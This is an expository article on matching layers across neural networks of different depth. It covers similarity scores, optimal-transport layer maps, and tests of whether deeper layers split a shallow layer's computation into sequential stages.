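# Layer correspondences between shallow and deep neural networks, and whether depth splits one layer's computation into steps

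## Layers, activations and what it means to match them

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer applies a learned transformation to its input and passes the result on. The number of layers is the network's depth, which can differ widely between networks that do much the same job. For example, the language model Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers, while Mistral-7B has 32. Researchers who compare the layers of two such networks often find that one layer of the shallower network resembles several consecutive layers of the deeper one. Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, took this pattern as a sign that the deeper network does in several steps what the shallower one does in a single layer. Whether that follows depends on what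 a layer does and what a "match" between layers measures.

### The residual stream

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer first converts each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a vector, a long list of numbers. A series of blocks, called layers, then modifies the vectors, and a final step turns the last vector into a prediction. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, followed by a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately.

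A transformer layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds something to it. If h is the incoming vector and f is the layer's computation, then

h_next = h + f(h).

The running vector h is called the residual stream, and f(h) is the layer's update. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that the stream is therefore the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far, and that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. Residual networks, a common family of image classifiers, use the same kind of addition.

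For two layers, the sum is

h₂ = h₀ + f₁(h₀) + f₂(h₀ + f₁(h₀)).

The last term matters most for comparing depths. The second layer's input includes the first layer's update, but the formula doesn't specify how much that update affects the second layer's output. The second layer might need f₁(h₀) to compute a useful update, or it might produce nearly the same update from h₀ alone. In the latter case, the two layers work in parallel, although the network runs them one after the other. The formula also shows why neighbouring layers tend to look alike. Their streams differ by one update, and where that update is small compared with the stream, they are almost the same vector.

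### Activation matrices and similarity scores

To compare layers across networks, researchers give both networks the same inputs and record the outputs of each layer. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a 2023 survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, describes the usual format, an activation matrix with one row per input and one column per unit, where a unit is a single coordinate of the layer's vector. In a language model, each token in a text has its own vector, so researchers must choose how to represent the whole text. Shah and Khosla average the vectors over the tokens, and other researchers keep only the last token's vector.

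The rows of two networks' activation matrices correspond, since row 5 is the same sentence in both, but the columns don't. Unit 5 in one network has no special relation to unit 5 in the other, and the networks may have different numbers of units. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kunz and colleagues, 2021) gives the simplest example of the problem this causes. If you shuffle the order of a network's units and subtract the new activation matrix from the original, the difference is almost never zero, even though only the order has changed.

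A similarity score is a rule that takes two activation matrices and returns one number while ignoring differences of this harmless kind. Scores disagree about which differences are harmless, and the main dispute concerns rotation. Suppose that two small networks, A and B, each have a layer of two units and see four pictures:

| Picture | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
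| Cat | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Cat and dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Network A has a cat unit and a dog unit. Network B has neither, but its four points are A's four points rotated by 45 degrees, so the distance between any two pictures is the same in both networks. Any score that depends only on the inputs' positions relative to one another therefore treats A and B as a perfect match. In symbols, B = AQ for a rotation matrix Q, and because QQᵀ is the identity, BBᵀ = AQQᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), one of the most common scores, is computed from matrices of this kind after subtracting each unit's mean, so it does not distinguish A from B. A score that pairs individual units is rotation-sensitive, meaning that it can change when one network's points are rotated. Here, the best one-to-one pairing gives a correlation of only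 0.71 between paired units.

There are reasons for and against ignoring rotations when comparing layers. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) argues for ignoring them. Reordering a layer's units is a special case of rotation and reflection, so scores that ignore both, such as CKA, also ignore the order of the units. Transformers provide another reason. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues note that rotating the whole residual stream leaves the model's behaviour unchanged if every weight matrix that touches it is rotated to compensate.

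Trained models don't fully fit this argument. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a model whose residual stream has 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of them took extreme values, which should not happen if the axes were arbitrary. Models trained with random rotations around each layer performed just as well, so the special axes look like a by-product of training. The researchers suspect they come from Adam, the standard training algorithm. In image networks, individual units seem to carry more meaning. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), which introduced a score that pairs units, reports that networks trained from different starting weights converge on similar units. A score that ignores rotations would not detect this.

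*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) warns that different similarity scores can lead to qualitatively different conclusions about which systems are alike. Whether two layers match is always relative to the score and the inputs used to compare them.

### Hard matches and soft maps

Take a shallow network with three layers, S1 to S3, and a deep one with six, D1 to D6. Comparing every layer of one with every layer of the other gives eighteen scores. With invented numbers, they might be:

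| | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | D5 | D6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| S2 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| S3 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

A hard match pairs each layer of one network with its single most similar layer in the other. Starting from the shallow network, S1 is matched with D1, S2 with D4 and S3 with D6, which leaves D2, D3 and D5 unmatched. S2 is more similar to D4 than to D3 by only 0.02, a difference that another sample of inputs could easily reverse. Starting from the deep network gives a different result, with D1 and D2 matched to S1, D3 and D4 to S2, and D5 and D6 to S3. A one-to-one pairing that includes every layer is possible only when the networks have equal depth, and here one has three layers and the other has six.

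Some researchers pair layers by relative depth instead of using the scores. Relative depth is a layer's position divided by the number of layers in its network, so S1 (1/3) pairs with D2 (2/6). It also makes it easier to compare many models at once. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses it to compare 23 language models, and finds that one measure of agreement between model families rises from 0.50 at the first layer to a plateau of 0.78 between 60% and 87% relative depth.

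A soft map replaces the pairs with a table of weights. Each shallow layer has a fixed amount of weight, its mass, to share out over the deep layers:

| | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | D5 | D6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| S3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The table now shows the near-tie between D3 and D4, and every deep layer has a match. However, a mass of 0.45 does not mean that 45% of the information in S1 appears in D2. The masses depend on the rules for filling in the table as well as on the networks. Shah and Khosla's method, multi-level optimal transport, has its own rules.

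Real language models show roughly the pattern of these tables. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, ran 2,048 web texts through 24 open models, listed each text's ten nearest neighbours at every layer, and counted how many neighbours two layers had in common. For every pair of models, layers at corresponding depths shared more neighbours than other layers did. Corresponding layers are not always at the same fraction of total depth. The early layers of the 80-layer Llama and the 32-layer Mistral model correspond almost one to one, and Llama's extra depth is mostly in the middle, where long runs of its layers resemble short runs of Mistral layers.

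A different method gave a similar result. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, trained a small network to reconstruct each layer of one language model from a weighted mixture of another model's layers. Across 42 ordered pairs of models, the mixture weights concentrated on bands of neighbouring layers, and allowing only one source layer per target layer made every retrieval measure worse. The drop in retrieval is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a mixture of several layers can use more information than any one of them.

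### Correspondence and stages

The claim that a deep network splits up a shallow layer's work has two parts:

- **(a) Correspondence:** one layer of the shallow network matches several consecutive layers of the deep one.
- **(b) Stages:** those deep layers are successive steps of the computation that the shallow layer performs.

Shah and Khosla observe that single layers of the shallower language model spread their mass over consecutive layers of the deeper one, and in the same sentence suggest that the computation the shallower model compresses into one layer is "decomposed across multiple processing steps" in the deeper model. The correspondence shows similarity between layers, but calling the deeper layers stages is a claim about cause and order. It would mean that the later layer, D2, needs what the earlier layer, D1, has computed, and would fail or do something different without it.

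If layer S1 of a shallow network matches both D1 and D2 in a deep one, this doesn't show that D1 and D2 split S1's computation into steps. An activation matrix records the state of the stream after a layer has run, but it doesn't show which earlier updates the layer relied on. Both layers could also match S1 because, for example, they write separate parts of the result, or because the stream hardly changes between them. A strong match with both layers could even count against the interpretation that they are steps. If D1 did only half of S1's computation, we would expect the stream after D1 to resemble S1's output less than the stream after D2 does.

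Networks can compute the same function with different hidden activations. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows this for networks with two layers and no nonlinearity, whose output is W₂W₁x for an input x and weight matrices W₁ and W₂. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing the weights with W₂Q⁻¹ and QW₁ leaves the function unchanged, because Q⁻¹Q cancels, but changes the hidden activations from W₁x to QW₁x. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange the hidden activations in the shape of an elephant while the network still solved its task with the lowest possible error. Two networks can also have identical hidden activations but compute different functions, if they share W₁ and differ in W₂.

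This proof covers a single hidden layer, so it does not directly apply to the order of several layers. The paper also reports that networks that must tolerate noise in their weights lose most of this freedom, so similarity between real trained networks is probably not an accident. That similarity still does not prove that the networks share a computation. Testing for stages requires interventions, such as removing D1 or swapping it with D2 and measuring the effect on the output.

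### From small networks to large ones

The difference matters most to people who want to understand large models by studying small ones. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks into understandable parts, has had much of its success on small models, and *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) calls its feasibility at billions of parameters an open practical concern. If deep networks generally split a shallow layer's computation into steps, researchers could use an explanation of that layer to learn what the matching deep layers jointly do, and then look for the intermediate results. If the layers only correspond, researchers would learn roughly where to look but little about what each deep layer contributes.

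Correspondence between layers may be enough for some purposes, such as transferring a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a layer's activations. Sudakov and colleagues trained probes on one model to detect false answers, then mapped another model's activations into the first model's activation space and applied the probes there. When the probes came from the smaller model and the activations from the larger, the average score was 0.658, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Pairing layers by relative depth did about as well, at 0.654.

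Circuits are harder to match. A circuit is a set of components, such as attention heads, that is enough to produce some behaviour, and explaining it includes showing which components depend on which. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, mapped importance scores for a small model's components onto a larger model, then checked how well the larger model kept its behaviour when only the top-ranked components were left intact. From the 1-billion to the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, a fixed map based on relative depth scored 0.25 on all six tasks, the same as a random map. The best learned maps scored between 0.35 and 0.54. A relative-depth rule cannot distinguish between attention heads in the same layer, so its failure is weak evidence against a match between whole layers, but it does show that matching layers helps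 little in matching their components.

On a multiple-choice task, the learned map from a 1-billion-parameter model to a 3-billion one recovered 103% of the score that direct analysis of the larger model achieved, but the map to an 8-billion model recovered only 50%. The transferred circuits scored about the same (0.48 and 0.51). The percentage fell because direct analysis worked far better on the 8-billion model, so the small model's circuit missed more of what could be explained.

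Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that "the same mechanism" can mean several things, among them the same function, the same position and the same relations to other components. Mechanisms can match in one of these senses but not another. Trott looked for attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in four sizes of the Pythia language models, with nine training runs of each. These heads appeared at about the same point in training, after roughly 1,000 steps, but their position in the network varied considerably more, especially between sizes. In Trott's terms, correspondence between layers mainly concerns position, while stages concern relations between components. In the induction circuit, a known example of stages, one head attends to the previous token and a head in a later layer uses the result to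 continue a sequence that has already occurred in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found that induction heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers.

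## Five ways several layers can do the work of one

Suppose layer S1 of a shallow network takes the residual stream from h to h + f(h). Suppose also that three consecutive layers of a deeper network, D1, D2 and D3, together take their residual stream from near h to near h + f(h), and that each of them matches S1. At least five arrangements would produce this, and only one of them makes the deep layers successive stages of processing.

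### The five readings

In the *stages* reading, which Shah and Khosla suggest, D1 computes an intermediate value, D2 uses it to compute another, and D3 uses that one to finish. This differs from the familiar picture in which each layer represents the input more abstractly than the layer before. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, call that picture compositional assembly. They point out that it predicts networks of different depth would match layer by layer from the bottom, and the deeper network would add new layers on top. A shallow layer would then match one deep layer, not several.

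In the *small steps* reading, each layer moves the state a short way along one smooth path. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (Lange, Kwok and colleagues, 2022) describes networks this way, with a wide layer able to take one large step and narrower layers taking shorter steps that add up.

In the *division* reading, each layer writes a different part of the result, and order does not matter. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) compares the middle layers of a language model to painters on an assembly line. One painter specialises in birds, another in wheels, and each either adds a few strokes to the canvas or passes it on unchanged. The picture would stay mostly intact if the painters changed places or all painted at once.

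On the *averaging* reading, each layer makes a noisy attempt at the whole change, scaled down so that k attempts add up to one:

h_k = h + (1/k) Σ (f(h) + e_j),

where e_j is the error of layer j. If the errors are independent and of typical size σ, their average has a size of about σ/√k. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, propose a close relative, in which the first layer of a group gives a rough estimate of the final result and the rest refine it. Because the later layers respond to the current estimate, that version lies between averaging and small steps.

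On the *persistence* reading, D1 makes the whole change and D2 and D3 barely alter the state, at least on the inputs under study, so all three resemble the same shallow layer. Liu and colleagues found something like this for about 0.4% of tokens in a small language model, mostly the first tokens of documents.

### Adding three bits and finding their parity

Two small tasks illustrate the difference between division and stages. In both, the stream starts with three bits, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each in its own coordinate.

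The task in the first example is to add up the three input bits. S1 writes x₁ + x₂ + x₃ into an empty coordinate t. In the deep network, D1 adds x₁ to t, D2 adds x₂ and D3 adds x₃. For the input 1, 0, 1, t goes from 0 to 1, stays at 1, and ends at 2. Each layer reads only its own input bit, not t, so the total is the same if the layers run in any order or all at once. Three such layers side by side are one wider layer. More generally, two feed-forward layers that receive the same input amount to a single layer with twice as many hidden units. *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues, 2025) uses this to speed up language models.

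After D2, the stream contains the sum of the first two bits. D3 does not use this sum, although it looks like an intermediate result.

Now suppose the task is parity, where the answer is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) note in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that flipping any one bit always changes the answer. Whether x₃ raises or lowers the answer therefore depends on the other two bits, so no layer can add x₃'s contribution without information about them.

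A two-layer network can do it in stages. Write ReLU(z) for the larger of z and 0, an operation that feed-forward layers commonly use. D1 computes the parity of the first two bits,

p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),

and writes it into an empty coordinate. D2 then applies the same formula to p and x₃ and writes the answer. For 1, 0, 1, D1 writes p = 1, and D2 finds two ones and writes 0. If D2 runs before D1 or beside it, the coordinate for p still holds 0, and D2 writes x₃ instead of the parity. That is wrong whenever x₁ and x₂ differ, which happens for four of the eight possible inputs. The network then does no better than a coin.

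The need for order comes from the deep network's method, however, and not from the task itself. With s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, one layer with three hidden units can compute the parity directly:

ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2).

For s = 0, 1, 2 and 3 this gives 0, 1, 0 and 1. Kozachinskiy and colleagues note that a large enough feed-forward network can compute any yes-or-no function of a fixed number of bits, but they also prove that no one-layer transformer can compute parity for inputs of every length. So a wide layer S1 can do in one step what D1 and D2 do in sequence. The parity network is an example of what we would see if Shah and Khosla's suggestion were right.

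### One large step or several small ones

For small steps, the comparison is between one update f(h) and k updates of size f/k. Starting from h₀ = h, the deep network repeats

h_{j+1} = h_j + f(h_j)/k,

so after k layers it has reached h + (1/k) Σ f(h_j). The shallow layer reaches h + f(h). The gap between them is the average of f(h_j) − f(h) over the steps, and it is small when f gives nearly the same update all the way along the path. If f changes by at most L times the distance moved, and L is small, the gap is at most about L/2 times the length of f(h), however many steps there are.

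A single number is enough to see this. Let f(h) = ah and start from h = 1:

| a | One step | Two steps | Four steps | Limit of many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.100 | 1.103 | 1.104 | 1.105 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.44 | 2.72 |
| −2 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

One layer and many layers agree to within half a percent when a = 0.1, but not when a = 1. When a = −2, the single layer swaps the points 1 and −1. A smooth differential equation on a line can't do this, because the two points' paths would have to cross at 0, and the paths of such an equation never cross.

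This example applies the same f every time. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (2017) treats that as a basic requirement for a procedure to be truly iterative, but the layers of an ordinary deep network each have their own weights. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, ask when such a network still follows a smooth path. For N layers with updates of size f/N, they prove that the distance from the path is at most

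C (e^L − 1) / (2NL),

where C depends partly on how quickly the update function changes from layer to layer. If neighbouring layers differ by a fixed amount however deep the network is, C can grow as fast as N, and extra depth brings the network no closer to a smooth path.

In one of their examples, each layer has a single weight θ, alternating between 1 and −1, and its update is θ²/N. Every layer adds 1/N, so the N layers add 1 in total. A smooth path through the same weights has to pass through θ = 0 between each pair of layers, where the update is zero, so it adds only 1/3. Small updates alone therefore don't make a smooth path. *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks* (Cohen, Cont and colleagues, 2021) found that very deep trained networks may approach a smooth path, a random one or neither, depending on the architecture.

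### The same band of similarity from all five

Under all five readings, D1, D2 and D3 can have a high similarity to S1, mainly because the stream carries h along. As an invented example, suppose h has length 10 and f(h) has length 3, at right angles to h. Each deep layer's score is the cosine of the angle between its state and S1's output, so a score of 1 means they point in the same direction.

With small steps, each layer adds a third of f(h). With division, f(h) is the sum of three parts of equal length at right angles to one another, and each layer writes one part. With averaging, each layer adds a third of f(h) plus an error of length 1 in a new direction. With stages, D1 and D2 each write an intermediate result of length 1 in a new direction, and D3 then writes f(h). With persistence, D1 writes all of f(h).

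| Reading | After D1 | After D2 | After D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Small steps | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Division | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Averaging | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Persistence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Before D1 acts, h already scores 0.96. The small differences between the rows depend on the lengths chosen, so they don't help distinguish the readings. Scores such as CKA compare many inputs at once, but they behave in much the same way when the part of the stream that the layers carry forward varies more between inputs than the layers' updates do.

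A finer similarity score would not solve the problem. The two-layer parity network, P, can be compared with a second network, Q, whose D1 also writes p but whose D2 ignores p and computes the answer directly from the three bits with the three-unit formula. On every input, P and Q have the same states after D1 and after D2, coordinate by coordinate. Any similarity score with a given shallow network, including a score sensitive to rotation, must therefore be the same for both networks, although D2 needs D1 only in P.

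The problem is not confined to networks as small as P and Q. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) warns that models may match on CKA while producing their behaviour through entirely different circuits. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) examines how far Braun and colleagues' separation of function from representation extends beyond linear networks, and concludes that in some cases the geometry of activations leaves the computation ambiguous. The one safe inference is from behaviour to activations. Klabunde and colleagues observe that if two networks behave differently, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification step explains the whole difference.

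### What five tests would show

P and Q differ in what D2 reads, so a useful test has to change D2's input or remove something D2 might depend on. Four of the five tests below do this. The other, the angle between updates, only measures the network as it runs.

Running two neighbouring layers in parallel means giving both the same input and adding both updates to it, which gives h₀ + f₁(h₀) + f₂(h₀). Calvo González and colleagues' transformer version removes only D1's influence on D2, and each layer's feed-forward part still receives the output of its own attention part. Sun and colleagues instead average the outputs of the k layers, which gives h₀ + (1/k) Σ f_j(h₀). This shrinks every update to 1/k of its size, so a bad result from their version does not by itself show that order matters.

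Swapping means sending the stream through D2 and then D1. Deleting means passing a layer's input straight to the next layer. The angle test compares the directions of f₁ and f₂ on the same input. In the last test, researchers decode a suspected intermediate result from the stream, replace it with a different value, and see what the next layer does.

In the table, (=) marks the cells in a column that predict the same outcome.

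| Reading | Run neighbours in parallel | Swap neighbours | Delete one layer | Angle between neighbouring updates | Alter a decoded result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages | Output fails | Output fails | Output fails | Near 90° if each result has its own direction (=) | Next layer's update changes to fit the new value |
| Small steps | Little change (=) | Little change (=) | Small loss (=) | Small | Next update hardly changes (=) |
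| Division | Little or no change (=) | Little or no change (=) | One part of the result goes missing | Near 90° if each part has its own direction (=) | Next update hardly changes (=) |
| Averaging | Little change (=) | Little change (=) | Small loss (=) | Near 90° if the errors are large (=) | Next update hardly changes (=) |
| Persistence | Little change (=) | Little change (=) | Little or no loss, unless the layer made the change (=) | Near 90° if the leftover updates are unrelated (=) | Next update hardly changes (=) |

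The parallel and swap tests can distinguish stages from the other four readings, but can't tell those four apart. Deletion can also identify division, provided the researchers measure the parts of the result separately. If the wheel painter is removed, the picture loses its wheels but the birds are unaffected. The angle identifies only small steps, and only when the angle is small. An angle near 90° is weak evidence, because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular.

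Averaging and persistence have the same entries in all five columns. Deleting several layers at once would distinguish them. Deleting both D2 and D3 would do almost no harm under persistence, because D1 made the whole change, but would remove two thirds of the change under averaging.

### Which tests could establish stages

If two layers can run in parallel without hurting performance, neither depended on the other's result on those inputs. A drop in performance is harder to interpret, because the small-steps reading predicts little change only when the whole path is short. In the example with a = 1, many small layers in sequence reach 2.72, but the same layers in parallel reach only 2. A rearranged layer may also fail because it receives a state unlike any it received in training, even if it doesn't depend on any particular result from its neighbour.

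Deletion has the opposite weakness, because removing a stage may do little visible damage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disable one attention layer of a language model, another layer can change its output to compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for single attention heads, though the repair is incomplete, varies from prompt to prompt and sometimes overshoots. A small loss after deletion therefore doesn't prove that the intact network didn't use the layer.

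Altering an intermediate result gives the most specific evidence. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, perhaps by adding the first two and then the third. The experimenter runs the network on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6, then repeats the first run, replacing the activations thought to hold the first sum, 3, with those from the second run, which should hold 9. If the network uses that sum, its answer should change from 6 to 12. Decoding alone can't show this, because a probe can find information that plays no causal role, and it would find p in both P and Q.

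In a residual network, the right change in the answer isn't enough to establish stages. In the division network, three layers each add one number to a running total. Replacing the total after D2 with 9 also gives 12, even though D3 never reads the total, because the stream carries the 9 forward and D3 adds its 3 as before. To establish stages, researchers have to check whether the next layer's update changes. In P, replacing p = 1 with p = 0 changes what D2 writes, while in Q, D2 writes the same answer as before.

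Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measure this kind of direct dependence without decoding anything. They remove an earlier layer's update from a later layer's input and compute how much the later layer's update changes relative to its original size. In a related test, they skip a whole layer and take the largest change over all tokens and prompts instead of the average, since a network may need some later layers only rarely. These measurements can show that a later layer depends on an earlier one, but not what the later layer gets from it.

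Researchers still need a decoder for that, and the choice matters. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, a sufficiently flexible decoder can make any algorithm appear to fit any network. It reports near-perfect scores even on networks with random weights. To make a convincing case for stages, researchers would therefore need to use a simple decoder, such as a linear one, and show that altering the decoded value changes both the next update and the final output as expected under the proposed algorithm.

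### Networks that mix the readings

One network can fit several of these readings, because each describes how particular layers work together on particular inputs. Sun and colleagues' analogy of layers as painters allows for this, because the wheel painter may add wheels only after seeing the body of a car.

Parity on eight bits shows how tests can give misleading results when some layers divide the work and others act as stages. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) break the task into a tree: the parities of four pairs of bits, then the parities of two pairs of those results, then the parity of the last two. Their transformer writes each intermediate parity as an output and reads it back in, but a deep network could compute each of the seven parities in its own layer. The four layers that handle the pairs of bits would divide the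 work of the first level, while the three levels would be stages.

If neighbouring layers in that network are swapped one pair at a time, only the swap of layers 6 and 7 breaks it. Layers 1 to 4 can go in any order. Layers 4 and 5 can be swapped because layer 5 needs only the results of layers 1 and 2, and layers 5 and 6 can be swapped too. Five of the six swaps therefore show no dependence, even though the network needs three successive stages to work. Swapping layers that are further apart would reveal more of the structure, and Csordás and colleagues note that the layers that interact in a language model are not necessarily close together.

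Liu and colleagues suggest that language models may combine stages with averaging in a similar way. When a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown", an earlier group of layers seems to retrieve stored information about the Space Needle, and a later group seems to extract "Seattle" from it. The later group depends on the earlier one, but within each group, several layers may compute noisy estimates of the same result.

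## Matching whole networks by optimal transport

Shah and Khosla base their suggestion on soft maps they computed with multi-level optimal transport (MOT), which they first circulated as hierarchical optimal transport. MOT solves the same kind of matching problem twice, first between the units of two layers and then between the layers of two networks.

### Shipping at the lowest cost

The problem is much older than neural networks. Peyré and Cuturi (2018), in *Computational Optimal Transport*, trace it to Gaspard Monge, who in 1781 described it in terms of reshaping one pile of sand into another with the least effort. In an economic version, mines hold a raw material, factories need it, and the goal is to find the cheapest way to ship it all. Suppose that two mines hold one tonne each, two factories need one tonne each, and shipping a tonne costs:

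| | Factory 1 | Factory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mine 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Mine 2 | 2 | 6 |

Factory 1 is the cheaper destination for both mines. If mine 1 ships there, mine 2 has to ship to factory 2, and the total cost is 7. If mine 1 ships to factory 2 instead, mine 2 can ship to factory 1, and the total is 4. The best overall plan can therefore match a source with a destination other than its cheapest one.

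Splitting shipments doesn't help here. If each mine sends half a tonne to each factory, the total is 5.5, halfway between the totals for the two pairings. Splitting never helps when there are as many mines as factories and every site handles the same amount. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, every valid plan is then a weighted average of one-to-one pairings, and an average can't be cheaper than the cheapest pairing in it. Checking every pairing would be infeasible, since 70 mines and 70 factories allow more than 10¹⁰⁰ of them, but efficient algorithms find the cheapest in about n³ operations for n mines.

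With unequal numbers, there may be no plan that gives each source a single destination. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, gives the simplest case, in which all the mass starts at one point and has to end up at more than one. Monge's version of the problem then has no solution. A later version, due to Leonid Kantorovich, lets sources split their supply. A plan becomes a table P, where P_ij is the amount that source i sends to destination j. If C_ij is the cost of sending one tonne from i to j, the optimal plan minimises

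Σ C_ij P_ij

while every source sends out its whole supply and every destination receives exactly what it needs.

### A cost for each pair of layers

MOT starts by comparing every layer of one network with every layer of the other. For layer ℓ of the first network and layer m of the second, the sources are the n units of layer ℓ, each with a mass of 1/n, and the destinations are the n′ units of layer m, each of which receives 1/n′. The shipping cost between two units is their correlation distance, 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their responses to the same inputs. The distance is 0 for units that rise and fall together, 1 for uncorrelated units and 2 for exact opposites. The cheapest plan, Q, gives the cost of the whole pair of layers:

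C_ℓm = min over Q of Σ (1 − ρ_ij) Q_ij.

Networks A and B, whose responses to pictures of cats and dogs differ only by a 45-degree rotation, have these costs:

| | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, cat unit | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| A, dog unit | 1.71 | 0.29 |

The optimal plan pairs the cat unit with B's unit 1 and the dog unit with B's unit 2, so the cost for this pair of layers is 0.29. The opposite pairing would give 1.00.

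This inner problem is the soft-matching distance from *Soft Matching Distance*. That paper compares units by squared distance rather than correlation, but for standardised responses the two give the same transport plan. The main advantage of soft matching over pairing each unit with its most similar partner is that wide layers no longer look similar to everything. In the paper's example, networks X and Y have three units each and nothing in common, while Z has six units. If each unit in X and Y is paired with its most similar unit in Z, both networks match Z perfectly, although they don't match each other. Soft matching has to include all of Z's units, which lowers Z's score with each of the other networks to 0.5.

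Requiring every unit to be matched can also mislead. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, simulated a reference network of 100 units and two candidates. The first candidate had counterparts of all 100 units, plus 60 noise units. The second had 100 units, only 80 of which had counterparts in the reference network. Soft matching ranked the second candidate above the first, by 0.415 to 0.339, because it had to match the noise units too. When the researchers allowed some units to stay unmatched, the first candidate ranked higher, by 0.715 to 0.645. MOT requires every layer to be matched, as well as every unit, so even a layer with no real counterpart has to match something.

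### From layer costs to a layer map

For networks with L and M layers, the costs C_ℓm fill a table with L rows and M columns. MOT then solves a second transport problem, in which the layers themselves are the sources and destinations. The layer map P minimises

Σ C_ℓm P_ℓm,

where every row of P sums to 1/L, every column sums to 1/M and no entry is negative. The inner costs do not depend on P, so the computer can work them all out first.

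For the three-layer and six-layer networks with invented similarity scores, we can take each cost to be 1 minus the score. Each shallow layer has a mass of 1/3 and each deep layer receives 1/6, so each shallow layer must send mass to at least two deep layers. In the lowest-cost plan, S1 sends 1/6 to each of D1 and D2, S2 does the same for D3 and D4, and S3 for D5 and D6. If both networks had the same number of layers, MOT would return a one-to-one match.

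This calculation does not use the layers' positions. If someone renumbered the deep network's layers at random, MOT would find the same matches under the new numbers. This is a strength of the method, because when early layers match early layers, the order must come from the activations.

The size of an entry P_ℓm doesn't measure the fraction of layer ℓ's representation that layer m explains, although Shah and Khosla describe it that way. If the similarity between S1 and D2 fell from 0.85 to 0.60, the optimal plan would stay the same and would still assign half of S1's mass to D2.

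### Testing the map on new inputs

To check whether the matches hold beyond the inputs used to find them, Shah and Khosla use them to predict activations. Let Y_m be the activation matrix of layer m in the second network. The prediction for layer ℓ of the first network is

X̂_ℓ = L Σ P_ℓm Y_m Q_ℓmᵀ,

where the sum runs over all layers m. The product Y_m Q_ℓmᵀ predicts each unit of layer ℓ from the units that Q matched with it. P then weights the predictions from different layers, and the factor L makes those weights add up to 1. For S1, the result is the plain average of a prediction from D1 and one from D2.

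The score is the correlation between a unit's real and predicted responses on the held-out 20% of inputs, averaged over the units of each layer and then over layers. It measures how well the second network predicts the first, so it depends on the order of the networks, although P does not. In most of Shah and Khosla's comparisons the second network is the deeper one, so a high score means that the deeper network's layers predict the shallower network's layers well, but the reverse may not be true.

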